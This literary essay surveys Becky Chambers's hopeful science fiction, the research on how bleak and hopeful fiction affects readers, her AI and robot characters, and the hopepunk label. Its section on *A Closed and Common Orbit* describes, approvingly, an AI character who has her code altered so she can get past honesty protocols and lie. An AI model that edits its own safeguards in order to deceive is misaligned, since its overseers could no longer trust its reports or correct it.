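# Becky Chambers on hopeful science fiction, hopepunk, and AI characters as people

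## Her first novels and her case for optimism, 2012 to 2018

Becky Chambers (born 1985) is an American science fiction writer, best known for two series. The Wayfarers novels follow the lives and work of ordinary people of many species, including humans, across a shared galaxy. The Monk and Robot novellas follow a travelling monk and a robot on a moon whose people long ago pulled back from ecological collapse. Both series have won Hugo Awards, the best-known prizes in science fiction. Chambers has argued in essays and interviews that readers need pictures of a future worth reaching and get too few of them.

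Chambers's family had jobs connected to the American space programme. Her father was an aerospace engineer, and her mother teaches astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. Chambers instead studied theatre at the University of San Francisco and then ran box offices for some years, as she told the trade magazine Locus in *Becky Chambers* (2018). Her colleagues spent their free evenings at other people's plays, while she went home to *Star Trek* and video games. She took this preference seriously and turned to writing science fiction, supporting herself with technical writing.

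In 2012, Chambers used Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects in advance, to pay for the roughly two months she needed to finish her first novel. She told Andrew Liptak, in *Space belongs to you* (2021), that her freelance work had dried up. She had resolved to drop the book if the campaign failed. She hoped for a traditional publisher but found none, and published *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* herself in 2014. Sales covered only the cost of the cover art, so she took an office job and assumed the book would go no further. That same year, at the World Science Fiction Convention in London, she had a few beers with a woman she did not know was an editor. Some months later the editor wrote to say that she had read the book, and Hodder & Stoughton published a trade edition in 2015.

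Chambers published the following books before her 2026 novel. The dates come from SF Encyclopedia's *Chambers, Becky* (2025), though the encyclopedia dates the second novel to 2015 and Locus dates it to 2016.

- *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* (2014, trade edition 2015): a young woman joins the mixed crew of a ship that bores wormholes, the tunnels that make interstellar travel possible.
- *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016): a ship's AI gets used to life in a humanlike body, and a girl grows up in a scrapyard.
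- *Record of a Spaceborn Few* (2018): daily life in the Exodus Fleet, the ageing ships that carried people away from a ruined Earth.
- *To Be Taught, if Fortunate* (2019): a stand-alone novella of space exploration, for which she leaned hard on real science.
- *The Galaxy, and the Ground Within* (2021): four aliens wait out a crisis at an interstellar rest stop, in the last Wayfarers novel.
- *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021): a tea monk in a personal crisis meets a robot, the first that anyone has seen for about two hundred years.
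- *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022): the second Monk and Robot novella, which Tor reissued with the first in one volume in 2025.

For years Chambers doubted that her first novel counted as a real science fiction book, because no planets blew up in it. She had some reason to, given the fashion of the time. Dystopias, stories set in societies much worse than ours and often meant as warnings, were selling well. So was grimdark, fiction in which the world is bleak, violence is common and decent people usually suffer for their decency. Her own genre, space opera, is large-scale adventure fiction set among many planets and species, and it is traditionally full of war and empire.

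### The case for optimism

Chambers gave her fullest response to the popularity of dark fiction in *The Case for Optimism*, an essay that the website The Book Smugglers published in March 2017. The essay does not use the terms "hopepunk" or "cozy", the two labels for hopeful fiction that others have since applied to her work.

She begins with a college course on the history of musical theatre, where she found that nobody could explain the death of vaudeville without the Great Depression, or the musicals of Rodgers and Hammerstein without the Second World War. She concluded that social change and art form a feedback loop. But all her examples show history shaping theatre. The rest of her case depends on stories changing society, and for that she offers only the image of art as a mirror that reflects light back if someone aims it well.

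Fiction in 2017 reflected people's fear, and Chambers thinks the fear was justified. She lists shrinking glaciers, failing antibiotics, stagnant wages and the sweatshop that probably assembled her computer. Audiences with such fears understandably wanted heroes who survive apocalypses, and saw truth in *Game of Thrones* when Ned Stark was beheaded for being honourable in a corrupt court. She calls this darkness "a healthy thing", because people need to examine their fears and warn of danger, and she counts some of these stories among her favourites. Although she writes happy endings herself, she thinks that responding to real trouble with nothing else would be sugarcoating it.

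Chambers objects to stories that offer only bleakness. She thinks hope without fear is naive, but she calls fear without hope "nihilism" and "paralysis". In her view, readers who have learned to accept that life is bleak will never change anything, so stories have to nourish people as well as warn them. Fictional heroes are always fighting for a better future that the audience does not get to see. She argues that showing that future matters as much as showing the fight, because people who have never seen it do not know what to aim for. She admits that she is biased, given what she writes.

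In the last step of her argument, Chambers refuses to rank optimistic stories that set out to change the world against those that just make one tired person feel better for an evening, calling the two aims "two sides of the same coin". She argues that care for individuals without thought for the common good breeds greed, while the reverse breeds injustice. This seems to me the weakest part of her argument.

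This argument holds for readers who are too exhausted to act, and Chambers has such readers in mind. Others may take comfort without going on to act. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, the psychologists Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) note that imagining an ideal society can inspire change or sharpen criticism of the present, but can also be a form of escape that simply compensates for present conditions.

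Chambers took the same position in interviews before and after the essay, asking for a balance of grim and hopeful stories rather than an end to dystopias. In 2015 she told Alyssa Favreau, in *Becky Chambers on The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, that the grim trend was understandable and that stories offering something to hope for were "equally important". The interview ran on The Mary Sue, where Chambers had once been on staff. In 2018, in Barnes & Noble's *Reverse Engineering the Future*, she again called it healthy to express fear through grimdark, and said she writes "the stuff that happens after the struggle".

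### Space opera from behind the heroes

She makes a similar argument about space opera. She told Strange Horizons in 2018 that she enjoys an exploding planet as much as anyone, but that if people tell only stories of war and conquest about space, they have a narrow view of the future. In the Wayfarers galaxy, war is far in the background, as an item in the daily news. Violence seldom reaches her characters, and it shocks them when it does, because she thinks most people experience it that way. Her entry in SF Encyclopedia notes that the Wayfarer's crew does without weapons and gets through its crises by cooperation and diplomacy, which is unusual in the genre. Favreau noticed that one of the biggest conflicts in the first novel ends when somebody files the right paperwork.

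Chambers's choice of characters is partly political. She told Favreau that real space programmes began with test pilots and the military elite, moved on to the intellectual elite, and now admit tourists who can pay. Space opera repeats the pattern with its war heroes and rebel leaders. She wanted a setting where space felt open to everybody, so she wrote about the people who walk through the spaceport behind the heroes. She also said that, because she is gay, she needed to write futures where she felt welcome.

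Her humans are not the heroes of the galaxy either, and in an undated interview with SciFi Fantasy Network she placed them on the lowest rung of the galactic ladder. She told Strange Horizons that they had to eat "an enormous dose of humble pie" to survive, and she made Earth largely uninhabitable to teach them humility. Her hopeful future therefore has a catastrophe in its past, and the hope lies in what people learned from it. She told Barnes & Noble that she believes only such humility will let the species make good long-term decisions.

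The same interview shows how she builds a hopeful society. For *Record of a Spaceborn Few*, she started from the premise that the Exodus Fleet had survived without class war or warring factions, then worked backwards to a way of life that could explain it. She ruled out dark explanations from the start. The novel gives readers the detailed picture of a cooperative society that she calls for in her essay, but it isn't evidence that such a society would last, because she assumed its survival.

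Chambers offered Strange Horizons a guess about why space opera is so full of battles, saying she did not know the literary history well enough to give concrete evidence. She traced the genre's roots to the height of European and American colonialism in the 1800s. In her account, it flourished in the early twentieth century, when the Western world was constantly at war, and the Space Race then brought real military posturing into space. After that, she suggested, writers included battles out of habit and because they are fun.

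Her own setting inherited much of this. She had deliberately built a classic galaxy, with huge governments, fallen empires and border wars, but wrote about the people who simply live there. By 2021 she was asking whether such a setting needed money, a military or colonialism at all, and she told Liptak she thought it did not.

### Whether bleak stories paralyse

Chambers cites the readers she regularly talks with as evidence for her claim about paralysis. Their accounts are good evidence of a demand for hopeful books but poor evidence of how dark books affect everyone else, since people who seek out her work have presumably had enough of dark books.

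Political scientists have tested something close to the claim. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 people of college age, randomly assigned to groups. Some read a passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two dystopian series for young adults, and watched clips from the film. The researchers' own summary for Good Authority reports that this made people more willing to justify violent rebellion against an unjust government, by seven to eight percentage points. Violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films had no such effect. The experiments showed no sign of paralysis. The *Hunger Games* groups rated how likely they were to sign petitions, volunteer, contact their representative or post about politics at an average of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for the control groups, a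 difference well within chance. Trust in politicians did not fall either. But the heroes of these stories fight back, so this is hardly fear without hope, and the researchers measured what people said they would do after one brief exposure.

Readers of climate fiction seem more like the people Chambers worries about. For *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 Americans who had read one of 19 climate novels, most of them grim. Only 26 percent of the answers about how the book made them feel were even slightly positive, and some readers reported feeling helpless. Schneider-Mayerson thought such feelings made people less likely to act. Yet 48.4 percent had discussed the book with friends or family, and some had changed small habits, such as using recyclable shopping bags. The survey relied on memory and self-report, and had no comparison group who had read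 something more cheerful.

In *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction*, Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2024) later tested dystopian, utopian and mixed climate fiction on 2,268 people in India and the United States. Malecki had predicted in an earlier conference abstract, *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes*, that dystopian fiction would make people less willing to act and that only the mixture would make them more willing, which is very close to Chambers's own view. In the American sample, however, dystopian fiction did more for people's intentions to act than the mixture did. The mixture helped only in India, and only indirectly, through the hope and fear it aroused. Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025) nonetheless reported that mixed fiction may work best.

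The evidence better supports her point about the compass. In two experiments with 413 and 440 participants, Daysh and colleagues asked people to picture and describe a future that had dealt with climate change. This made them more hopeful, which in turn raised their intention to join collective action. Picturing a dystopia also raised that intention, through fear, but the effect was clear only in the second experiment. Participants imagined these futures themselves, though, rather than reading about them in a novel. The kind of future also matters. Julian Fernando reports in *Imagining Our Future* that thinking and writing about a green utopia made people more eager to change their society, while a science fiction utopia had no such effect. Chambers's Fleet is communal and runs on salvage, so it doesn't fit neatly into either type.

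Hopeful messages can also fail. Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, warn that audiences may argue against a bright climate future that seems unrealistic to them. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that messages saying society could solve climate change had little effect on engagement. In *Hope or fear?*, Koolen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2026) had 142 children listen to passages from a climate novel. The children's intentions to act dropped slightly whether the passages were hopeful or fearful.

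Chambers was talking about the effect of reading many stories over time, but these researchers tested single stories or asked about single books. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) gave Americans either a dystopian or a realist short story about climate change. Both stories made readers more worried, but the effect was no longer detectable a month later. A single story is therefore unlikely to paralyse readers for long if it is bleak, or to give them a lasting sense of direction if it is hopeful. The effect of reading either kind for years is still unknown.

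## AI and robot characters written as people, 2014 to 2022

The Wayfarers galaxy is hopeful because its species cooperate, but that cooperation excludes artificial minds. Its government, a multispecies alliance called the Galactic Commons, lets people buy a conscious AI, choose its personality and install it in a ship or a shop. Chambers's first two novels follow one such AI and her successor. Both make friends, and the successor eventually gets a body, but neither gains legal rights. In the Monk and Robot novellas, by contrast, humans have let their conscious machines go.

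### Lovelace and the ban on AI bodies

Lovelace, or Lovey, runs the ship in *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet*, and the crew know her only as a voice. Agnieszka Dzięcioł-Pędich explains in *Do Androids Dream of Human Bodies?* that ships in this galaxy used to have video panels where an AI could show a face. Manufacturers dropped them because customers grew attached to their AIs and bought fewer new models. Lovey has to obey direct commands about the ship and can only make suggestions to the crew. She and Jenks, the technician who installed her, are in love.

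Lovey would like a body, mostly for Jenks's sake, though she worries about being in only one room at a time. She has no patience with the Friends of Digital Sapients, AI rights campaigners who assume that every AI wants a body. She calls this an "incredibly organic bias". Jenks believes AIs deserve equal treatment, but he thinks they work in fundamentally different ways from living beings, and that the campaigners harm their own cause by getting the science wrong.

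The law allows AIs in ships, orbital stations, buildings, vehicles and drones. It bans body kits, officially "mimetic AI housings", which pass for a living member of some species. A kit can eat and drink, appears to age, and switches itself off at the end of the species' normal lifespan. Anyone who makes, buys or owns one faces a penalty. The authorities also permanently deactivate the kit without transferring its software, so the AI dies for an offence that the law attributes to someone else. Jenks tells Lovey that if they were caught, he would go to jail and she would be gone.

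Pepper, a friend of Jenks who repairs and trades technology, gives the only explanation of the ban. As Dzięcioł-Pędich summarises it, AIs in bodies would force the Galactic Commons to redefine humanity, and it is neither ready nor equipped to support a new kind of life. Pepper doesn't mention any danger from AIs, and on her account the law exists to spare everyone the trouble of recognising them. Dzięcioł-Pędich objects that Chambers never fully explains why most citizens despise AIs, and guesses that contempt helps citizens keep control of minds as intelligent as their own.

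Jenks buys a kit on the black market, but the couple give up the plan after the authorities arrest a human crewmate for being a clone. The arrest makes the danger real to Jenks and shows that in this galaxy even a human can be illegal because of how he was created.

Lovey then suffers severe damage, and the crew's last resort, a total reset, wipes her memory. Chambers treats this as a death. The Lovelace who wakes up knows everyone's name and job but finds the idea of loving Jenks alien, and fears the crew will uninstall her for not being Lovey. Pepper thinks the newcomer deserves to exist, but that Jenks should not have to live with a reminder of Lovey. She offers the new AI a home on another world and the body kit Lovey had wanted, and the new AI accepts, though she had never asked for a body.

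### What Sidra loses and gains

*A Closed and Common Orbit* begins with the journey to that home, during which the AI names herself Sidra. On the ship she could see every room and the space outside. Now her vision is "a narrow cone fixed straight ahead", and she hates not knowing what is happening behind her. She prefers to sit in corners, and Pepper's partner, Blue, moves the furniture so she can. She has also lost her constant connection to the Linkings, the galaxy's version of the internet. Because the kit's memory is small, she has to choose which memories to delete.

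Sidra does not feel that the body is hers. When Blue says she looks upset, she answers that the kit looks upset. Lovey chose the face that Sidra sees in the mirror, and Sidra thinks of herself as the mistake that killed Lovey. Her pleasures also work differently from a human's. When the kit detects something a living person would enjoy, it calls up a pleasing stored image.

Sidra's most dangerous handicap in *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016) is that she can't lie. She can't switch off the honesty protocols in her software, so a direct question could expose her and send her friends to prison. She gets by on vague answers and technical truths until she takes an online university programming course. Since an AI can't edit its own code, she asks Tak, an alien tattoo artist she has befriended, to help her change it.

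Dzięcioł-Pędich quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that a full AI might redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and notes that designers in the Galactic Commons have prevented this by locking AIs out of their own code. Sidra gets around that safeguard, and Chambers presents this as growing up. Chambers doesn't answer Hawking's fear, because Sidra needs to lie mainly about her own existence.

Late in the novel, Sidra leaves her body kit and installs herself in Pepper's ship to help with a rescue. She finds that as a ship's AI she is a tool again, and realizes that the kit, despite its limits, lets her run her own life. By the end she has opened a bar called Home, with data banks in the basement that restore some of what she had lost, and has worked out how to search the Linkings while appearing to read. She has made the body suit her kind of mind, and she treats it as equipment she can lend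 to a friend.

### Pepper's childhood

Pepper gives Sidra a home and takes her seriously as a person, but she also makes decisions for her. They quarrel bitterly when Sidra wants to leave the kit and install herself in Pepper's house. Pepper also tries to keep her from joining the rescue mission because she fears an arrest. After secretly changing her own code, Sidra wonders whether Pepper would be proud or hurt, as a teenager might wonder about a parent.

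Alternating chapters explain why Pepper cares so much. She began life as Jane, a cloned slave child in a place where children were punished for asking about anything beyond their task. She escaped after an explosion when she was ten, and an AI called Owl brought her up in a scrapyard. As an adult, Pepper sets out to rescue Owl. Sidra empties her own memory to make room for Owl and fights off an upgrade program that would have overwritten her. Afterwards she lends Owl the kit so that Owl can be physically affectionate with Pepper.

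In a Strange Horizons review, M. L. Clark reads the novel's two stories as parallel journeys toward full personhood and concludes that growing up is probably no easier for one kind of mind than for another. Clark points out that Tak, Blue and Owl have also had to find new purposes after losing old ones.

Jane was made for labour as deliberately as Sidra was made to run ships. Jane's origin will not make readers doubt that a ten-year-old girl is a person, so they cannot consistently use Sidra's origin against her. They may still doubt that software feels anything, and Jane's case does not address that doubt because she is human. Chambers settles the matter by telling the story from Sidra's point of view, where her fear and boredom are plain.

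### How the robots of Panga left

Chambers described the background of *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) in her interview with Liptak. The people of Panga, a small moon, were heading for ecological collapse, and robots staffed all their factories. One day every robot became conscious, and nobody knows why. "To humanity's credit", Chambers said, everybody stopped at once, because they were not going to force the robots to work. People asked the robots what they wanted and invited them to join human society. The robots "very politely declined", as Chambers told the podcaster Sarah Wendell. They replied that they knew only what humans had built, and wanted to see what the world was like without humans in it. They walked into the wilderness and stayed out of contact until the events of the novella.

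Critics have described the robots' departure as a labour dispute. In WNYC's *A Monk And A Robot Meet In A Forest*, the reviewer writes that the robots went on strike and that humans decided to respect their agency. A review in Strange Horizons calls the departure "a global labor walkout" that forced the Pangans to abandon their factories. In that account, humans change because they have lost their workforce. Chambers gives them more credit by having them change out of conscience before the robots have made any demand.

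Chambers's version is more hopeful and requires more faith in people. She also made it easier for them to choose to free the robots, because the factories were ruining the moon and freeing the robots was prudent as well as right. She never tests whether people would have freed them if they had depended on the robots' work to survive. Chambers did not claim to have based her setting on evidence. She told Liptak that she was having fun after the hard science of *To Be Taught, if Fortunate*, and that her approach to the new series was "Because I said so."

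### Mosscap, an object of equal worth

Splendid Speckled Mosscap, the robot that ends the silence, is named, like all its kind, after the first thing it noticed on waking. It meets Sibling Dex, a monk who goes by "they" and travels between villages serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Mosscap has come to ask what humans need, a question close to the one humans once asked the robots. Chambers told Wendell that care starts with this question, because any other approach means deciding for other people what is wrong with them.

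Mosscap insists that Dex call it "it", explaining that robots are machines and machines are objects. It then adds, "We don't have to fall into the same category to be of equal value." This complicates any description of Chambers's robots as people. Mosscap is a person in the sense that others must respect its interests and choices, but it doesn't base its claim to that respect on being like a human. It doesn't mean "object" as an insult, just as it doesn't mean to insult Dex when it later reminds them that they are an animal.

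Mosscap then tells Dex that nothing has a purpose, and that it is enough to exist in the world and marvel at it. The line has some force because Mosscap's central compartment still bears a serial number and the words "Property of Wescon Textiles, Inc". Unlike Mosscap, who doesn't think it needs a purpose, Sidra was still looking for one in the novel Chambers published five years earlier. She found it in rescuing Owl, and decided that she would be content if she never had another.

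The robots also live in ways that have little to do with humans. Mosscap is "wild-built", meaning that other robots assembled it from the parts of dead ones. It inherited "remnants" with those parts, which are something between instinct and memory. It has a remnant of chairs, though it has never sat in one. Robots could repair themselves forever, but they choose to break down and die, because immortality would set them against the natural world they want to understand. One of them, Fire Nettle, walked up a mountain and spent six years watching a sapling grow.

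Lyz Peel, writing in Strange Horizons in 2026, calls Mosscap "resolutely nonhuman". The description fits how robots are born and die, but it fits Mosscap's conversation less well. Mosscap is chatty and curious, admits to being afraid of the human world, and comforts Dex as a wise friend might. Brianna Best, in *Review of A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, suggests calling Mosscap a "mechanical consciousness" instead of an artificial intelligence, because "artificial" would imply that its mind is unnatural next to Dex's. The robots also seem to her more concerned with being than with doing.

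### Her reasons for writing them this way

Chambers has said much less about why her AIs are people than about why her futures are hopeful. In a 2017 interview with The Mary Sue, *Author Becky Chambers Shares Her Sci-Fi Writing Secrets*, she said she chose Pepper and Lovelace for her second novel because "I really wanted to see where they ended up." That explains why she returned to the characters, but not why she had written an AI as a person. She told Liptak that Pepper's half of the book grew out of her first rejected short story, about a girl building a spaceship in a junkyard. She started Sidra's half from scratch.

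In Spirits' *Episode 238*, a 2021 podcast, one of the hosts praised Chambers for making room for different bodies, with Sidra as an example. Chambers replied that humans are not "the default template for the universe", and that she hates the idea that everything else is a weird variant of us. She then discussed aliens and deep-sea animals and did not return to AI, but this is probably the closest she comes to giving a reason for writing AI characters as people. Lovey's complaint about organic bias and Mosscap's defence of objects both apply the same idea to machines.

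Her comments on robots are brief. When Daryl Maxwell asked her in *Interview With an Author* what inspired *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*, she began with "a lifelong love of robots" and also listed her disagreement with the idea that technology must be nature's enemy. She expanded on the second point with Wendell, arguing that people are animals and that what they make is part of nature too. She said technology "is just tools" and that it is up to us whether it works in harmony with the world.

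This fits Panga's green cities much better than it fits Mosscap, because the robots' history is about machines that stopped being tools. The hosts of the podcast Writers Drinking Coffee suggest a grander motive in their episode notes, which describe Chambers as exploring kindness, compassion and even "humanity" through the eyes of a construct. Their description of the books is fair, but Chambers does not say in the interviews why she made her AIs people rather than threats, so readers can only infer her reasons from the fiction.

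### Too human, or too harmless

The most common doubt about these characters is that they are too nice. Dzięcioł-Pędich observes that Lovey, Sidra and Owl are all essentially good and never endanger anyone. They are also all female, and stereotypically gentle, caring and emotional. She wonders whether male AIs would have had the same traits, or would have been more like the dangerous AIs people now predict. Within the story, a company designing an AI to look after a crew would presumably give it a caring temperament, and the people around these AIs treat them with love, but Chambers chose those circumstances. The complaint about gender doesn't apply to Mosscap, which is an "it", though it is just as gentle.

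Other readers see Chambers's AI characters as human beings in disguise. The reviewer for the South China Morning Post called Lovelace a kindly version of HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and read Sidra's story as a distillation of human fears such as madness, self-hatred and slavery. The review was admiring, but it points to a limit in the portrayal. Sidra's senses and memory are convincingly strange, but her loneliness and guilt are immediately familiar. Chambers needs that familiarity to make readers care about Sidra, and it leaves open what anyone would owe to a mind whose feelings they could not recognise.

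In *Solarpunk Strategies*, Sarah Richardson (2025) describes Mosscap's people as the "robot ecologists" of solarpunk, fiction about societies that have learned to live sustainably with nature and technology. Nobody programmed the robots to care about the wilderness, and she argues that if such care can arise in a factory machine, anxious readers may hope for it in humans too. She cites Brandon McWilliams, who interviewed readers of the novella and found that several were somewhat more willing to engage with the subject of AI after reading about Mosscap, although Chambers herself later rejected generative AI.

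Richardson also responds to Luka Dowell's complaint that solarpunk art often takes robots and computers out of the economy that produced them and puts them in a utopia without changing either the technology or the world. She answers that Chambers changes both, since the robots leave human control altogether and humans have to rebuild their society without them. In a review for Strange Horizons, Gautam Bhatia raises a narrower version of Dowell's complaint, wondering how a society opposed to extracting resources can provide everyone with a computer, even one built to last a lifetime.

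The robots' departure answers Dowell, but it also lets Chambers avoid a harder story in which humans and robots on Panga have to share a city or divide up the work. After two centuries apart, they have nothing to fight over. In *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022), she brings Mosscap into human territory, where one of the settlements is technophobic, as the Los Angeles Public Library's *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* notes. But Mosscap is a single guest asking people what they need. The Wayfarers novels contain more conflict, since the law would destroy Sidra if it found her, but the threat comes entirely from organic beings. Neither series has a conscious machine whose wishes would do people serious harm.

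## The hopepunk and cozy labels and the dispute over comfort, 2017 to 2023

In July 2017, four months after Chambers published her essay on optimism, the fantasy writer Alexandra Rowland posted on Tumblr: "The opposite of grimdark is hopepunk, pass it on." In Den of Geek's *A Hopepunk Guide*, Rowland recalls writing the line off the cuff. Within hours, people who liked the word were asking what it meant, and Rowland had to work out an answer. Within two days, people were sharing screenshots of the post on Facebook and Twitter.

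Rowland answered more fully in an essay, the closest thing hopepunk has to a manifesto, which describes kindness in a cynical world as a political act and a form of rebellion. Rowland told Den of Geek that "punk" is the operative half of the word and means defying authority and "punching back against oppression". Readers kept ignoring that half, and Rowland thinks this was because they were hungry for gentleness. To Rowland, though, sometimes the kindest thing to do for someone is to stand up to a bully, which "takes guts and rage". Rowland's favourite example is Sam Vimes, a policeman in Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels who starts out drunk in a ditch and later faces down armies.

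Hopepunk does not promise that the good side will win. *The Hopepunk Debate* (Buhlert, 2018) quotes a passage in which Rowland compares hope to "spitting on a wildfire", something people do even if it is useless. Rowland adds that acting alone is almost always pointless and that strength comes from acting as a community. Rowland told Den of Geek that nobody ever wins the fight for good, and that the fight itself is the point.

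Buhlert reports that Aja Romano's December 2018 Vox article brought the word to a much larger audience. By September 2021, Publishers Weekly's *The Good Fight* (2021) described many new hopepunk books and linked their appeal to the pandemic, wildfires and economic trouble. As the word spread, people often overlooked the angry half of its definition. Salon Futura's *What Is Hopepunk?* says its writer had vaguely assumed that such a book must be unchallenging, heartwarming and relentlessly positive, until a panel at a Finnish convention corrected the impression.

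### Which labels Chambers accepts

Other people applied the label "hopepunk" to Chambers. In 2021, the online magazine Tor.com ran an excerpt from her last Wayfarers novel under the headline "Embrace a Hopepunk Future". A 2023 article listed on the site's Wayfarers page uses the word to argue for a television series. The hosts of Writers Drinking Coffee call her hopepunk's "standard bearer".

Adventure Journal's *What Can Conservation Learn From Science Fiction?* (2022), a review first published by High Country News, goes further and states that Chambers embraces the hopepunk label. It quotes a 2021 interview in which she described looking at the world with all its grimness and tragedy and saying, "No, I believe this can be better," and added, "That to me is punk as hell." The reviewer's claim seems fair, since she was defending "punk", the half of the word that matters most to Rowland. But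 she used it to describe believing in a better world rather than fighting, which is what Rowland means by it.

The difference affects how well the label fits her books. Rowland told Den of Geek about writing stories in which communities rather than heroes solve problems, people find ways around violence, and a small kindness can change everything for the person who receives it. This could describe the Wayfarers novels. The Monk and Robot novellas are harder to call hopepunk. Rowland has called hopepunk "grubby, because that's what happens when you fight", but Panga is very clean, and its people settled their great struggle two centuries before the story begins.

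Chambers herself described *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* as "solarpunk science fantasy," both to Liptak and to Sarah Wendell on the Smart Bitches, Trashy Books podcast. She also told Wendell that a "keen interest in solarpunk" was among the things that led her to write it. In *Feeling Solarpunk*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, David (2023) credits the two novellas with popularizing the genre. Following the scholar Stacey Balkan, he expects solarpunk to include a politics of liberation as well as solar technology.

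The label "cozy" came from interviewers. The podcast Imaginary Worlds called its 2021 episode about Chambers *The Cozy Worldbuilding of Becky Chambers*, and one of the hosts of Spirits told her that she recommends the Wayfarers books to friends as "Cozy Sci-Fi". Chambers accepted the word, saying "I wanted it to be cozy, I wanted it to be low key," so that readers could slip in easily and feel at home in space. She was describing the mood she wanted, and didn't say whether she considered cozy science fiction a genre or herself one of its writers.

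Chambers applies even the label "space opera" to her work with reservations. When asked on the same podcast to define the term, she said that ten people would give eleven answers. She thought her work qualified in that it drew on *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, but not in the traditional sense, because her characters are working people who have no effect on galactic politics.

### Hope when she does not feel it

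In September 2022, Chambers gave an online talk on queer and feminist science fiction for McGill University in Montreal. The talk reminded the student who covered it for The Bull & Bear, in *Cozy Civilization Creation*, of hopepunk and solarpunk, though Chambers's quoted remarks use neither word. "The after is what interests me," she said. Most of her stories take place once a struggle is over, and she sees it as her job to argue that the struggle was worth it by showing what people gained.

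The people in her fiction still have work to do. Chambers said that no solution fits everyone, so a society will always have to look for those who have "fallen through the cracks and margins" and do better by them. She believes that things can improve, but repeated that people first have to know what they are aiming for.

A bookseller at the talk asked Chambers how she turned darkness into light. She replied that hope can exist only in the face of fear, which is close to what she had written in 2017. For this reason she always includes some unfair or frightening moments, though sparingly.

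She also told the McGill audience that the more scared and angry she is, "the more gently I write". She assumes that other people are frightened too, and tries to write what she would want someone to say to her. When she starts to feel that nothing can be done, she resists and writes something beautiful.

Chambers's calm books are not a reliable guide to her own state of mind. In The Planetary Society's *"To Be Taught, If Fortunate" with Becky Chambers* (2026), a doctoral student in astronomy asked what had given her the hope to write such a positive story about space travel. Chambers answered that she had written it while very angry about where things were heading. She said she writes hopeful futures because she needs to give herself hope, not necessarily because she feels it. She also said it would be naive to think science fiction alone could change where things are heading. She compared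 scientists and the people who fight for their funding to marathon runners, and herself to someone handing out water bottles and orange slices at the side.

She set a similarly modest goal for science fiction in an interview with the climate magazine Grist. In an excerpt in Ground News' *'For Anybody Who Could Use a Break'*, she says the genre's key goal is to tell people "it doesn't have to be this way", and that a negative future can do this as well as a positive one. By that standard, a novel can succeed without showing how to reach the world it describes.

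In April 2023, Chambers discussed imaginary societies with Annalee Newitz, a science journalist and novelist, at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking (Chambers and Newitz, 2023, *Resisting Dystopia*). Newitz had written on a publisher's blog about a thirst for stories in which people muddle through disasters because they care for each other. Newitz called their own novels "Topian", meaning neither utopian nor dystopian, because present society is not as hopeless as some people fear or as perfect as others claim.

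The foundation's summary of the evening places Chambers slightly closer to utopia than Newitz. That fits what she told Liptak about Panga, which she called a "near-utopia", not perfect but "a pretty good place to be". The summary also reports that she noted, with some glee, that her stories have no traditional protagonists or all-encompassing villains.

### Comfort as a necessity

Chambers meant *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* to be comforting. She told Wendell that she and her friends kept meaning to watch the dramas critics were praising, but were so burned out that they put on cartoons, old favourites and cooking shows instead. She loved the children's programmes, but they weren't about anyone her age. As an experiment, she tried to write something for adults that "felt like pure comfort" and met the same need. She dedicated it to anybody who could use a break.

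Chambers uses the novella's religion to argue for taking comfort seriously. Panga's six gods include a god of mysteries, who covers the arts and sciences, and a god of constructs, who covers everything people make, from tools to society. Dex serves the God of Small Comforts. Chambers told Wendell that people spend their lives trying to understand the world and building things to help them do it. Both are exhausting, she said, and comfort gives people "the strength to do both". She thinks Western societies wrongly treat rest as optional, or as something people must earn. In *Charlie Jane Anders and Becky Chambers on the Power of Storytelling*, she told Literary Hub that the tea is "not a cure-all" but a little help in getting through the day.

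Chambers also doesn't make comforting others look easy. Dex means well but is bad at the job at first, and later finds it both satisfying and draining. Chambers wanted to show that having compassion doesn't mean knowing how to deliver it, and that care takes focus and hard work.

Chambers came to her views on rest through burnout. Her wife's cousin, a professional cellist, spends hours each week looking after her instrument and buys it a seat on the plane. Chambers's wife pointed out that a writer is her own instrument and needs the same care. Chambers told Wendell that artists measure a project by how much they bled into it, an idea she wants to "completely uproot". She also said that people can make things for pleasure without selling them. At McGill she recommended Jenny Odell's *How to Do Nothing* as a challenge to the "late-stage capitalist trap". Her defence of comfort is partly a complaint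 about how people have to work, so it is awkward to call it unpolitical.

### What her answers leave standing

Some readers find that too little happens in her books. In his 2021 WIRED profile, Jason Kehe calls her both boring and a hope for the future. Chambers more or less agrees about the plots. She told Liptak that they are not "big" or "chewy", that readers will find "people talking to each other", and that a writer can build a whole book out of that. She thinks quiet, slow stories are a comfort when life is fast and anxious, but she isn't trying to change the taste of readers who want more plot.

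A more serious charge is that comfort makes people passive. In *A Psalm for the Wild-Built and A Prayer for the Crown-Shy*, Harris (2025) finds the novellas pleasant but unrealistic, and warns readers who want to resist dystopia that "getting comfortable will undermine your goal". Harris thinks John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar*, a much bleaker novel, was better preparation for the present than the optimistic space adventures of the same period.

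Chambers has a good answer for people who are already working for change, since they can't keep it up without rest, but it is weaker for everyone else. In her 2017 essay, she valued a story that merely cheers one reader up as highly as one that sets out to change the world, so she can hardly promise that readers will act once they have rested.

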